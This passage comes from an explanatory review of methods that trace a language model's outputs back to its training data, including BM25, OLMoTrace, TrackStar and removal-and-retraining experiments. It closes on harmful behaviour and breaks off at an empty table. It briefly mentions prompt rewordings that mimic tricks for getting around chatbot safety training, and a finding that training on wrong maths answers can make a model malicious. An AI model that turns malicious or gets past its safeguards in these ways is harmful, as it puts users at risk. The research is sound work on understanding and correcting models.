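- a paraphrase: "J.-B. Forest, a native of the French capital, rarely travelled."
- a distractor about someone else: "Jean-Baptiste Morel was born in the city of Paris."

The corpus has a million documents with an average of ten words each. "Jean-Baptiste" occurs in 1,000 of them, "Paris" in 20,000, "born" in 50,000 and "city" in 100,000. "Forest" also occurs in 20,000, since most search engines ignore capital letters and so count the ones with trees. The words "was", "in", "the" and "of" each occur in half a million. (All of these numbers are invented.)

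| Document | Words shared with the query | Sum of rarity scores | Length multiplier | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Jean-Baptiste, Forest, was, born, in, Paris | 19.11 | 1.22 | 23.3 |
| Distractor | Jean-Baptiste, was, born, in, the, city, of, Paris | 18.89 | 1.05 | 19.8 |
| Paraphrase | Forest, of, the | 5.30 | 1.00 | 5.3 |

BM25 correctly ranks the statement first. But it ranks the paraphrase, which also gives Forest's birthplace, far below a sentence about another man.

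Even the correct result is fragile, because the statement leads by only 0.2 before the length correction. If the same six words were part of a twenty-word sentence, that sentence would score 13.2 and the distractor would rank first. BM25 also ignores what the words mean together, so "Jean-Baptiste Forest was not born in Paris" would score 22.1, ahead of both the distractor and the paraphrase.

A more distinctive name helps a lot. If Forest had a surname that occurred in only ten documents, the statement would score 32.6 and the paraphrase 12.9. The distractor would still outscore the paraphrase, but only because it contains the same first name. With a different first name, the distractor would score 12.5 and come last.

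Since BM25 doesn't use the model, it would give the same ranking for any model that answered "Paris", including one never trained on these documents.

### The first fact-tracing benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues built the FTRACE benchmark in 2022 and included BM25 mainly as a reference point. They made training examples from sentences by hiding either the subject or the object of each fact, then trained mT5-base, a model with 580 million parameters, to fill the gap. The queries were template sentences about the same facts, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___".

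Scoring every training example with gradients would have taken too much compute, so each method ranked a shortlist for each query. The shortlist contained all the supporting examples, BM25's top 100, 100 examples with the same answer as the query and 100 random ones. This favored the methods that use the model, because the shortlist left out most of the wrong examples they could have ranked highly. It didn't help BM25, whose top 100 results were all on the list.

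The table gives the best result for each type of method, after Akyürek and colleagues had tried different layers and checkpoints. They used BM25 with its default settings.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6% | 60.9% |
| Gradient cosine (TracIn) | 62.4% | 57.5% |
| Hidden-state cosine | 64.3% | 57.9% |
| Gradients and hidden states combined | 67.7% | 61.6% |

BM25 was clearly the best method at ranking a supporting sentence first, and it was about level with the combined method over the first ten results. Akyürek and colleagues left out influence functions that use an inverse Hessian because these took too much compute, so BM25 outperformed simpler gradient methods but was not tested against anything like EK-FAC.

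The query about Mishal Husain, to which the answer is the BBC, illustrates the mistakes. All three individual methods first returned a sentence about her joining a BBC spelling show. The gradient method then returned a sentence about a physicist called Tasneem Zehra Husain, and the hidden-state method returned one about a BBC sitcom, *The Vicar of Dibley*. BM25's third result began "He now works for the BBC", which matches the query's wording but is about somebody else.

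Two other results suggest that the model-based methods worked partly by matching text. Hidden-state search worked best with the output of the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model takes context into account. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that much of its success came from similar vocabulary. The gradient method scored 62.4% with checkpoints from pretraining and 48.6% with checkpoints from fine-tuning, even though the model learned these facts during fine-tuning. A method that traces causes should not normally do better when it ignores the training run that taught the fact, though the fine-tuning score may be lower because the model had too little left to learn by the later checkpoints.

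BM25 lost its lead on the benchmark's synthetic part, where entity spellings and relation wordings both vary. On average, 52% of BM25's top ten results were supporting sentences, compared with 99.5% for gradients and 97.1% for hidden states. A fine-tuned model can learn that "entity-4" and "IV-entity" refer to the same entity, but BM25 treats them as unrelated words. The shortlists again favored the model-based methods, so those methods' scores are upper limits.

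### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

FTRACE's training set is far smaller than a typical pretraining set. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that covers the full training data of OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data for the largest model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool highlights the parts of a response that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

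Finding the matches is the hard part, because a response of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 different spans, and scanning trillions of tokens for each one would be impractical. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle and then deciding whether to go backwards or forwards. Each step halves what remains, so searching a list of a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

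For each word in the response, the tool looks up everything from that word to the end. The corpus rarely contains such a long passage, but the search still ends at the place in the sorted list where the passage would have been. Because the list is sorted, one of the two entries next to that place must share the longest opening with the passage, so a single search finds the longest match that starts at that word. The tool cuts matches off at the ends of sentences and discards any that lie inside longer matches.

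It then keeps the rarest matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each match, which is much like adding up BM25's logarithms. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and merges the overlaps. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the response as the query. Search and retrieval take about 4.5 seconds per response on a machine with no graphics processor.

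Exact matches often come from documents about something else. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the results for 98 conversations, after checking that its ratings mostly agreed with a person's. It judged the top document relevant in 63% of the conversations, and off-topic or too general to be useful in the rest.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents their tool retrieves as having caused the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. They are a bit more optimistic when explaining why they built the tool, citing a heuristic that training examples with overlapping text are likely to be influential, but they didn't test this by retraining.

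The warning about evidence is justified. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, illustrates the tool with a response about the singer Celine Dion. One match ends with "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and the next starts with "Charlemagne, Quebec". Each half occurs somewhere in the training data, but neither match contains the claim that she was born in Charlemagne. A response with an invented birthplace could have produced similar matches.

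One of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows why a match is weak evidence of a cause. OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and the tool found one line of the model's working in the training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have memorised it, but a model that could do the calculation would have written the same thing.

Small changes in wording can also hide a source from exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace beat another method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than HST's. Each new name splits a long match into short pieces that many files share.

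### Whether the advantage is only shared wording

Jiao and colleagues tested whether shared wording explains BM25's lead by running the same methods on a small version of FTRACE and on their own dataset with swapped entities.

Their version of FTRACE has 285 queries, ten supporting examples for each query and 5,000 irrelevant examples. For the new dataset, they took simple factual prompts with one of 20 answers, such as "Italy". In half of the training examples for each answer, they replaced the correct answer with a particular false one, such as "Canada". They added 3,000 unrelated facts and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. The queries are prompts that the model had not seen in training and that it completed with the false answer all five times.

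The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. LESS is a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data.

| Method | FTRACE, Recall@50 | FTRACE, MRR | False answers, Recall@50 | False answers, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.8% | 79.7% | 23.6% | 68.3% |
| RepSim | 45.0% | 54.7% | 55.2% | 75.8% |
| Gradient dot product | 4.9% | 3.2% | 46.5% | 78.6% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.9% | 26.5% | 58.4% | 83.9% |
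| LESS | 16.5% | 31.7% | 57.3% | 80.7% |
| DataInf | 4.9% | 3.2% | 47.5% | 78.5% |
| EK-FAC | 8.7% | 8.3% | 48.5% | 88.1% |

BM25 fell from first place to last. On Llama-3.1-8B, which was too large for DataInf and EK-FAC, BM25's recall fell from 87% to 31%, while gradient cosine rose from 26% to 63% and RepSim from 37% to 63%.

The two halves of the table come from different datasets, so these numbers don't measure how rewording affects BM25. The maximum possible recall also differs, because a top-50 list can hold all ten supporting examples in FTRACE but only about four fifths of the roughly 60 relevant examples for each false answer.

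The bigger problem is that the test counts training examples as relevant even when they don't support the model's answer. One training example gives "Canada" as the answer to "Caciocavallo was created in the country of", and in one query the model completes "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The sentence about cheese doesn't state or imply anything about where Ferrero died. The model seems to have learned to answer "Canada" when it should answer "Italy", and the task is to find the examples that caused this. This is a reasonable test of causal influence, but a poor score on it doesn't show that BM25 is bad at finding documents that state a fact.

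The new task also allows a shortcut, which is to retrieve examples with the same answer as the query. Akyürek and colleagues noticed that model-based methods tend to do this. It leads to mistakes on FTRACE, where examples can share an answer but state different facts, as with the thousands of people born in Paris. It helps on the false answers, because every relevant example has the same answer as the query. Jiao and colleagues give no result for a baseline that only matches answers, so it is hard to know how much the gradient methods gained from the shortcut.

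One test of whether the examples mattered to the model was to remove each method's top ten examples for each entity and retrain. After the examples picked by gradient cosine were removed, Llama-3.1-8B gave the false answer to only 1% of the queries, compared with 20% for RepSim, 27% for BM25 and 33% for the gradient dot product. The differences were smaller on the two 1B models. On Pythia-1B, every method ended up between 12% and 18%.

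Jiao and colleagues ran a similar test on FTRACE with BM25, RepSim and LESS. For Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 found 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50 and LESS found only 4%. But the model still answered 39% of the queries correctly when retrained without BM25's top ten examples, and 29% when retrained without LESS's. They report no results for removing random examples, which would show how much of each drop came from training the model again.

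### Changing the wording of the prompt

A more direct way to test text search is to keep a document that states the fact and change how people ask about it. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), a Microsoft study, uses 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. It adds paraphrases that keep an article's facts and "anti-documents" that cover the same topic but omit the fact that answers the question. Given a question and a model's response, a method has to put the source among its top ten results. The responses come from nine open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters.

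Each question has a plain version and four altered versions, which imitate the tricks people use to get around a chatbot's safety training. The altered versions replace words with synonyms, set up a role-play, add irrelevant text or ask indirectly. The table shows Recall@10, averaged over the nine models.

| Prompt | Best baseline | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Synonyms | 39.1% | 44.4% |
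| Role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The abstract of *DataDignity* gives the baseline average as 35.0%, from seven search methods, while the results table gives 37.3%, from eleven. Either way, the comparison gives the baselines an advantage, because the results table uses the best one for each model and type of prompt.

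The trained scorer is a small neural network that places responses and documents in the same space. Training uses responses with known sources and moves each response closer to its source and farther from other documents, including the anti-documents. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier trained it on plain questions about some of the articles and tested it on the others.

The baselines didn't include BM25. Most were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers and search by meaning, so the results mainly show how well that kind of search handles altered prompts. The only method that matches words, MinHash, never scored above 0.5%. MinHash estimates what fraction of two texts' combined content appears in both. A 20-word answer can overlap with an article of 500 distinct words by at most 4%, even if the article contains the whole answer. BM25 has no such limit and gives extra weight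 to rare names, so it might have done much better.

The scorer's advantage also comes partly from its training rather than from the model's internals. It can use the model's hidden states, text embeddings of the question and answer, or both. On plain questions, the text embeddings worked best. Hidden states were most useful when synonyms had replaced the original words, where their recall was more than three times as high. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information text search misses. But the scorer must be trained on a large set of responses with known sources, and nobody has one for a real pretraining corpus.

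The gap also depends on the model. For plain questions to TinyLlama, the smallest of the nine, an off-the-shelf embedding search that used the question and the answer found 77.1% of the sources, and the scorer found 78.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best baseline found 33.3% and the scorer found 76.7%.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier present all of this as a way to find documents for a person to inspect. They say a high rank is evidence that a document supports the response, but not proof that the document caused it.

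### When text search is enough

Text search works best when the query contains a distinctive name. A search for "Caciocavallo" can find the few documents that mention the cheese, but a question about what cats like to do has no rare word to search for. If the name has several spellings, it makes sense to search for each one, and to add an embedding search if the documents may describe the fact in other words. Both kinds of search take far less compute than computing gradients.

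Text search also requires access to the training data. OLMoTrace was possible because the Allen Institute publishes OLMo's training data, but many developers keep theirs secret. Gradient methods and RepSim need the same access, as well as the model's weights. An ordinary web search can find a page that makes the same claim, but it can't show that the page was in the training data.

The question also has to be about provenance. A publisher may ask whether a corpus contains its articles, or a fact-checker may ask where a false claim appears. They can rule out a wrong document by reading it for a minute or two. A missed document is a bigger problem, because they can't tell from the top results that a relevant paraphrase is ranked 5,000th.

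A developer who wants the model to stop repeating a false claim has a harder job, because the model might still repeat the claim after they delete every document that makes it and retrain.

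## The case that a fact's source and a prediction's cause are different things

The documents that state a fact are not always the ones that most increase a model's chance of giving it as an answer, so a fact-checker and a developer may need different rankings. Chang and colleagues scored the same rankings on whether each method's top documents stated the fact and on whether training on those documents made the model more likely to give the answer. Text search did better on the first measure, and their own gradient method, TrackStar, did better on the second. Even training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability only a little over half as much as training on TrackStar's top documents.

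### How TrackStar works

TrackStar turns the gradient of each document, and of the query, into a short list of numbers and then compares the lists:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L(z) / √V)

score(z, q) = G(z)·G(q) / (‖G(z)‖ ‖G(q)‖)

It starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter except the token embeddings. The loss covers all the tokens in a document but only the completion in a query.

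The first correction divides each entry of the gradient by √V, where V is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. Adafactor, the optimizer used in training, had already calculated V, so this adds almost no computation. The correction stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating every comparison. Both the document's and the query's gradients are corrected, so each parameter's contribution to their dot product is divided by V. This is the same as using a Hessian with the V values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

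Next, P compresses the gradient with a two-sided random projection, like LoGRA's. Chang and colleagues pooled the layers into eight blocks and separated the attention weights from the others, which gave 16 groups. They compressed each group to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, for a total of 65,536 per document. The compressed gradients for 365 million documents took up 87 terabytes. TRAK corrects for curvature only after projection has mixed the parameters together, so it can't single out one troublesome parameter as TrackStar's first step does.

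R is a second approximation of the Hessian, calculated from the compressed gradients. When Chang and colleagues estimated it from the training documents alone, the same documents kept ranking highly for many queries because they imitated the template of the prompts. They therefore mixed in a matrix estimated from the queries:

R = λ·R(queries) + (1 − λ)·R(training)

This shrinks the directions in which most queries have large gradients, mainly those for the template. λ was set to 0.9 or 0.99, depending on the corpus, so that about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions shrank. Using the queries' matrix alone would have greatly inflated directions that are rare among the queries.

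The last step divides each list by its length, so the score is a cosine.

Suppose the projection leaves only two numbers, one for the template "was born in the city of:" and one for Jean-Baptiste Forest. The query is (4, 1), the quiz page full of blank birthplaces is (4, 0), and Forest's biography is (1, 2). The quiz page has a cosine of 0.97 with the query, and the biography has 0.65. If R is 16 in the template direction and 1 in the other, multiplying by R^(−1/2) divides the first number by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The query becomes (1, 1), the quiz page (1, 0) and the biography (0.25, 2). The biography now has the higher cosine with the query, 0.79 compared with 0.71 for the quiz page.

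Unlike an influence function, TrackStar gives two documents the same score if their corrected gradients point the same way, even if one gradient is ten times as long. Its score for a document also depends on which other queries went into R. TrackStar is therefore better understood as a search for documents whose effect is specific to the query.

### Two tests on 5,415 facts

Chang and colleagues pretrained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, a public collection of English web pages. They took 5,415 facts from T-REx, a dataset that links facts to Wikipedia sentences, and wrote a prompt template for each of its 97 relations. One query is "Carleton College is located in the following country:", completed with "USA". The facts range from obscure ones, whose two entities appear together in only a few C4 documents, to very common ones. The completion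 is always the correct answer, even for the 1,592 queries that the largest model got wrong.

In the first test, each method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. On average, 2.5 of them stated a given fact. Gecko is a Google embedding model that searches by meaning. Tail-patch scores are in percentage points, so +0.90 means a rise from, say, 20% to 20.9%.

| Wikipedia sentences | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
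|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90 |
| Labelled supporting sentences | – | – | +0.52 |

TrackStar still led on the tail-patch score when it was measured with only the top document for each query instead of averaged over ten. It scored +1.90, compared with +0.94 for Gecko, +0.89 for the labelled sentences and +0.81 for BM25. TrackStar also scored at least twice as high as BM25 with two other sets of prompt templates.

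However, this first test shows which sentences would change a model if it trained on them next. It doesn't trace anything to training data, because the models trained on C4 and the T-REx sentences were new to them except where C4 contained the same text.

In the second test, the candidates were all 365 million documents in C4, which the model really had trained on.

| C4 documents | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
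|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

TrackStar found a supporting document in its top ten for about half the facts, and BM25 did so for more than four fifths. But TrackStar's documents raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's did.

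### Long gradients and large corpora

Dividing by the length of the gradient had the largest effect. On C4, it raised the tail-patch score from +0.04 to +1.95, and including all of R added only another 0.16. Without this division, the top documents were often long and irrelevant, similar to what Hanawa and colleagues had found with image classifiers.

The Wikipedia test shows how much each step contributed. The plain gradient dot product had an MRR of 0.064 and a tail-patch score of +0.35. Dividing the gradients by their length raised these to 0.266 and +0.65. The optimizer correction and an R estimated from the training documents were close substitutes because both correct for curvature. Using them together gave 0.295 and +0.87. Mixing the queries into R then raised the MRR to 0.365 but the tail-patch score only to +0.90, so the mixed matrix mostly helped TrackStar find documents that state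 the fact.

TRAK's results show how misleading a small test can be. In the usual version of the FTRACE test, each query has only about 300 distractors, and Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401. Among all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001. A method that ranks a supporting document above 99% of the others would place it about fourth with 300 distractors, but about 196,000th with 19.6 million.

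Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's collapse to the lack of division by length and to its use of a single factor per document to weight the log-odds gradients. Using a separate factor for each token raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122. This result seems to conflict with that of Yu and colleagues, who got better results with no weighting. The difference may come from the kinds of text used. In an ordinary sentence, many of the tokens a model predicts confidently are the ends of words and stock phrases, so giving them full weight adds noise. In Yu and colleagues' retraining test, only the answer tokens counted towards a document's loss.

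### What the influential documents contain

Chang and colleagues read TrackStar's top documents to see why so many of them didn't state the fact. Most were at least loosely related to the fact, and 62% contained all or part of the answer. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 documents, close to 40% of the top ten documents stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name.

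Some documents seem to make a general kind of answer more likely. The top result for "Disneyland is named after:" was a page about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. The page contains nothing about Walt Disney, but it fits the pattern of a place name that includes a person's surname. Other documents simply repeat the answer. When the model wrongly gave the language of "Présent" as English, TrackStar's third result was a page that repeated a notice that an entry was "only available in English and All Languages".

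Others match part of a name. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top result was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The second was a one-line comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete. Even if the model knew nothing about Shumye, his first name would have suggested Ethiopia and made Addis Ababa a good guess. The page about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec fits the same pattern, since a French first name makes Paris more likely.

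A few documents supply a step in an inference. The top result for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says he was born in Amsterdam. This doesn't strictly entail that he spoke Dutch, so it counted as a miss, although most people would consider it decent evidence.

Some results are noise. The top document for "Cadillac was formed in the city of:" was an announcement for a comics podcast. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive documents can score high because many weak similarities add up, especially if the model learned the fact early and the better documents now have very small gradients.

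One can think of an explanation for almost any document on these lists. The explanation about Ethiopian first names is plausible, but nobody trained the model without the professor's biography to see whether its answer changed. TrackStar's high average tail-patch score shows that some of the documents in its top ten affect the model's predictions, but not that the strange ones do.

### Facts, reasoning and larger models

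The gap is even wider when the answer isn't something a person would look up. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They used EK-FAC to rank a sample of 5 million pretraining documents for 40 questions of each kind, on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The questions included naming the tallest mountain in the world and working out (7 − 4) × 7 step by step.

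For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer to a factual question appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or code. A document that strongly influenced one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, while each factual question had a mostly separate set of influential documents.

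A search for the numbers in (7 − 4) × 7 would therefore miss most of what influenced the answer. Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, after adjusting for how predictable each answer was. If thousands of worked examples each contributed a little, no single document is the source of the answer.

Chang and colleagues found that the gap for facts narrows as models improve. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training, and they suggest that more capable models rely more on documents that state the fact. The rise could also occur because larger models are better at telling people and places apart, which makes their gradients more useful for search, whatever documents the models learned from. Much of the gap remains even in the largest model, which was used for the table of Wikipedia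 results.

Ruis and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, though neither study settles whether the gap will close. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 22 of 40 factual questions (55%) with the smaller model, but only 12 of 40 (30%) with the larger one. Only 16 questions were the same for both models, and the researchers chose each set of 40 so that the model got half of them wrong.

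Grosse and colleagues' earlier finding may reconcile the two results. They found that the documents that influence larger models are more abstractly related to the output. A large model could learn more from a paraphrase that states a fact in unfamiliar words. That paraphrase would count as a supporting document in Chang and colleagues' test, but it might not contain the exact answer that Ruis and colleagues looked for.

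### What one extra training step measures

The claim that supporting documents have less influence rests on the tail-patch score, which favors gradient methods. If the training step is small, its effect on the query is

change in the query's loss ≈ −η · ∇L(q)·(∇L(z) / √V)

where η is the learning rate. This is nearly TrackStar's score before the projection, R and the division by length. Both use the same gradients from the same finished model, so TrackStar has a rough forecast of the test result, while BM25 has no information about it.

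The advantage isn't automatic. The gradient dot product should also predict the effect of a small step, but it scored only +0.04 on C4. Chang and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that dividing by the gradient's length helped here, and concluded that it removes noise. The optimizer may also explain why it helped. Adafactor normally caps the size of each update, so a document with a very long gradient may move the parameters no further than one with a moderately long gradient. The gradient's direction would then matter much more than its length, and a cosine measures only direction. If this conjecture is right, TrackStar suits the test even better than the formula implies.

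The comparison with the labelled sentences is also uneven. TrackStar chose ten sentences out of 19.6 million for their large predicted effects, while the supporting sentences were the two or three that happened to state the fact. Suppose that the effects of training on irrelevant sentences are normally distributed, changing the answer's probability by zero on average with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points (an invented figure). The ten sentences out of 19.6 million with the largest positive effects would each raise the probability by about one percentage point. These effects would be real, but they could depend on where the parameters happened to be at the end of training. A sentence that states the fact could have a much larger effect than a typical sentence and still have a smaller effect than these ten.

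The score is also too low for documents from which the model learned a fact early in training, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. When the model got a fact wrong, the labelled supporting sentences raised the answer's probability by 1.10 points and TrackStar's choices raised it by 1.42, a ratio of 1.3. When the model got the fact right, the increases were 0.32 and 0.69 points, a ratio of 2.2. The gap was wider for facts the model had already learned, and those are the facts for which someone would most want to know which documents it learned from.

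Finding out what an answer depended on requires removing documents and training again.

### Removing the documents that state a fact

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues chose 50 facts from the FTRACE benchmark that mT5-small had got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They then removed one of three sets of training examples, fine-tuned the original model again, and averaged the results over eight runs.

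| Examples removed | Number | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34 points |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10 points |
| All labelled supporting examples | 10,780 | 12 points |

The last row is surprising because the model still got 88% of these facts right after losing every example labelled as stating them. BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding those examples (MRR of 0.77 versus 0.42), but removing the examples BM25 retrieved reduced accuracy less than removing TRAK's.

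Two details make these numbers hard to interpret. The sets have different sizes, so removing TRAK's set may have caused a larger drop than removing the labelled examples partly because it removed more data. Park and colleagues also measured each drop from 100%, the accuracy of the model they had used to choose the facts, but a new training run would get a few of these facts wrong even with all the data. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment, runs with nothing removed averaged 86%, so chance alone could account for the drops of 10 and 12 points. After they corrected both problems, the surprising result still held, and removing all the labelled examples lowered accuracy by only 9 points.

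Park and colleagues offer three explanations. Some labels may be wrong, although they doubt this accounts for such a large difference. The model may combine facts, inferring that the largest pyramid is in Egypt because it is in Giza and Giza is in Egypt, even if that conclusion never appeared in its training data. Or it may learn a pattern of language, so that a sentence saying a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it work out that a person from Korea is Korean.

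Pretraining is another likely explanation. mT5-small was pretrained on a huge amount of web text, which probably stated many of these facts. The model could have learned something about a fact from that text and still got it wrong before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on other people's birthplaces may then have taught it how to answer this kind of question, while the answer itself came from pretraining. If so, Park and colleagues removed the labelled examples from fine-tuning but left the fact's original source in place. The experiment still shows that a developer can delete every supporting document from a fine-tuning set and barely change the answers. It is weaker evidence about a model that was never trained on the fact at all.

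Experiments that train models from scratch avoid this problem. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) and Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that removing or anonymising mentions of an entity made models less likely to learn facts about it. But Nadkarni and colleagues also found that removing the documents that mention both of a fact's entities didn't fully explain which facts a model learned. Christoph and colleagues (2025) found that models could recall some facts whose two entities never appeared together in the training data. They attribute this to expectations about likely answers and to knowledge of related facts.

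Misra and Mahowald (2024) found a similar effect in grammar. They removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and a model trained on the rest still learned the construction, apparently from related ones.

Sindlinger and colleagues used the same approach to test influence scores. They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical construction. They kept a test case only if the full model preferred the right version and the second model didn't, which is good evidence that the full model learned it from the removed sentences. Then they checked whether TrackStar, K-FAC and gradient similarity ranked those sentences highly for the full model.

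They also calculated an influence contrast, a document's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. A page that teaches the model to name some city after "was born in" raises both scores, so most of its effect cancels. Forest's biography should raise the score for Paris but not for Lyon. This helps separate evidence for one fact from general expectations about a type of question, though a page that makes Paris a more likely answer for everyone would still have a high contrast.

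The documents with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or construction itself. The proportion that did varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had learned. So the tail-patch score and fine-tuning don't fully explain the mismatch.

### Citing and paying for sources

A chatbot that cites sources needs documents that state its claims, and text search finds those more reliably. If the chatbot answered that Forest was born in Paris and cited the page about Le Divelec's animated GIFs, the citation would be useless to a reader even if the page had influenced the answer. Forest's biography, found with BM25, would support the claim, but it would be a mistake to tell the reader that the model learned his birthplace there, because the model may have guessed.

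Paying the owners of training data is harder because people first have to agree what the payment is for. The biographer deserves a payment for providing facts, but a payment for changing what the model does might go, for this answer, to people who wrote pages about other Jean-Baptistes. If forty biographers had all stated the same fact, payments based on leave-one-out effects would give almost nothing to any of them.

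Current influence scores are also poorly suited to calculating payments. TrackStar's score is a cosine, so it can rank documents but can't measure how much each one contributed. Payments based on influence could reward pages that repeat common answers, like the page with the notices about English. Yu and colleagues warn against relying on document-level scores for copyright and credit, because the evidence for a fact may be in only a few of a document's tokens.

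*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) compared the average influence of each data source with a measure of how useful the source had been in training. In several subject areas, sources with more influence tended to be less useful. The experiments were tiny and preliminary, and the study suggests that influence estimates may be unreliable with so little data. It therefore treats influence as one signal among several. The result is too weak to base prices on, but it also gives data owners little reason to trust influence scores.

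### Deleting facts and correcting errors

The right way to delete a fact depends on why someone wants it removed. If a person asks a company to remove their home address from its training data, the company has to find every document that contains the address, whether or not those documents influenced the model, and text search is the obvious tool for that.

The removal experiments show that deleting the supporting documents may not be enough to stop the model from giving the answer. Deleting documents with high influence scores as well could work better, but it would also remove material that teaches the model how to answer similar questions. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, this lowered accuracy on other facts involving the same relations. Either way, the developer has to retrain the model and ask it the question again, preferably in several wordings.

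Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's false answers often don't come from false documents, although debugging often starts from the assumption that they do. They ran TrackStar on the 1,592 wrong answers from their largest model and found a document stating the model's answer for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were actually right. The model had called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset listed "comedian", and it had placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the dataset referred to the one in Australia. Far more of the documents matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing.

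When a model guesses, there may be no document stating its answer to delete. The model can say that an obscure Jean-Baptiste was born in Paris even if no document claims it, and removing everything that links French names with Paris would do more harm than good. Adding a document that states the correct answer is more promising. In the tail-patch test, a single training step on a supporting sentence raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 1.10 points for facts the model had got wrong, more than three times the increase for facts it already knew.

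A developer can also correct some errors without finding their cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that Guide Labs designed to be easier to inspect. The developer checks which concepts inside the model contributed to an output, retrieves similar training data, and then strengthens or weakens a concept without retraining. The retrieved documents can help the developer understand the error, but their similarity to the output doesn't show that they caused it.

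## Which methods find the data behind harmful behaviour

A developer whose chatbot has started giving harmful answers may want to find training data that looks harmful, or data whose removal would stop those answers. These are often the same documents, but not always. A refusal to explain how to build a bomb closely resembles harmful data, but training on it makes the model safer. Training on wrong answers to school maths problems can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, even though the data looks innocent.

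It is reasonable to look both for training documents that seem harmful and for those that cause harmful behaviour. Anyone can check whether a document seems harmful by reading it, and a guide to identity theft probably doesn't belong in a chatbot's training data, whatever its effect on the model. But deleting the most alarming documents may leave the cause of the model's behaviour in place. Many tests still check only whether a method finds harmful examples that the researchers planted.

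### Unsafe examples among ordinary conversations

Jiao and colleagues repeated their test on three public safety datasets, with fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Models trained on the mixture behaved unsafely more often than models trained on the conversations alone, so the unsafe examples had an effect as a group. The queries were other unsafe examples from the same datasets.

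The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. This is close to the average precision across the unsafe examples, where the precision for each one is the share of unsafe examples among everything ranked at least as high. If there were only two unsafe examples and a method ranked them first and fourth, it would score (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A random ranking would score about 0.01, because fewer than 1% of the examples are unsafe.

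The table shows the average score across the datasets, first without and then with the added refusals of toxic requests. DataInf and EK-FAC again ran only on the smaller model.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | With refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
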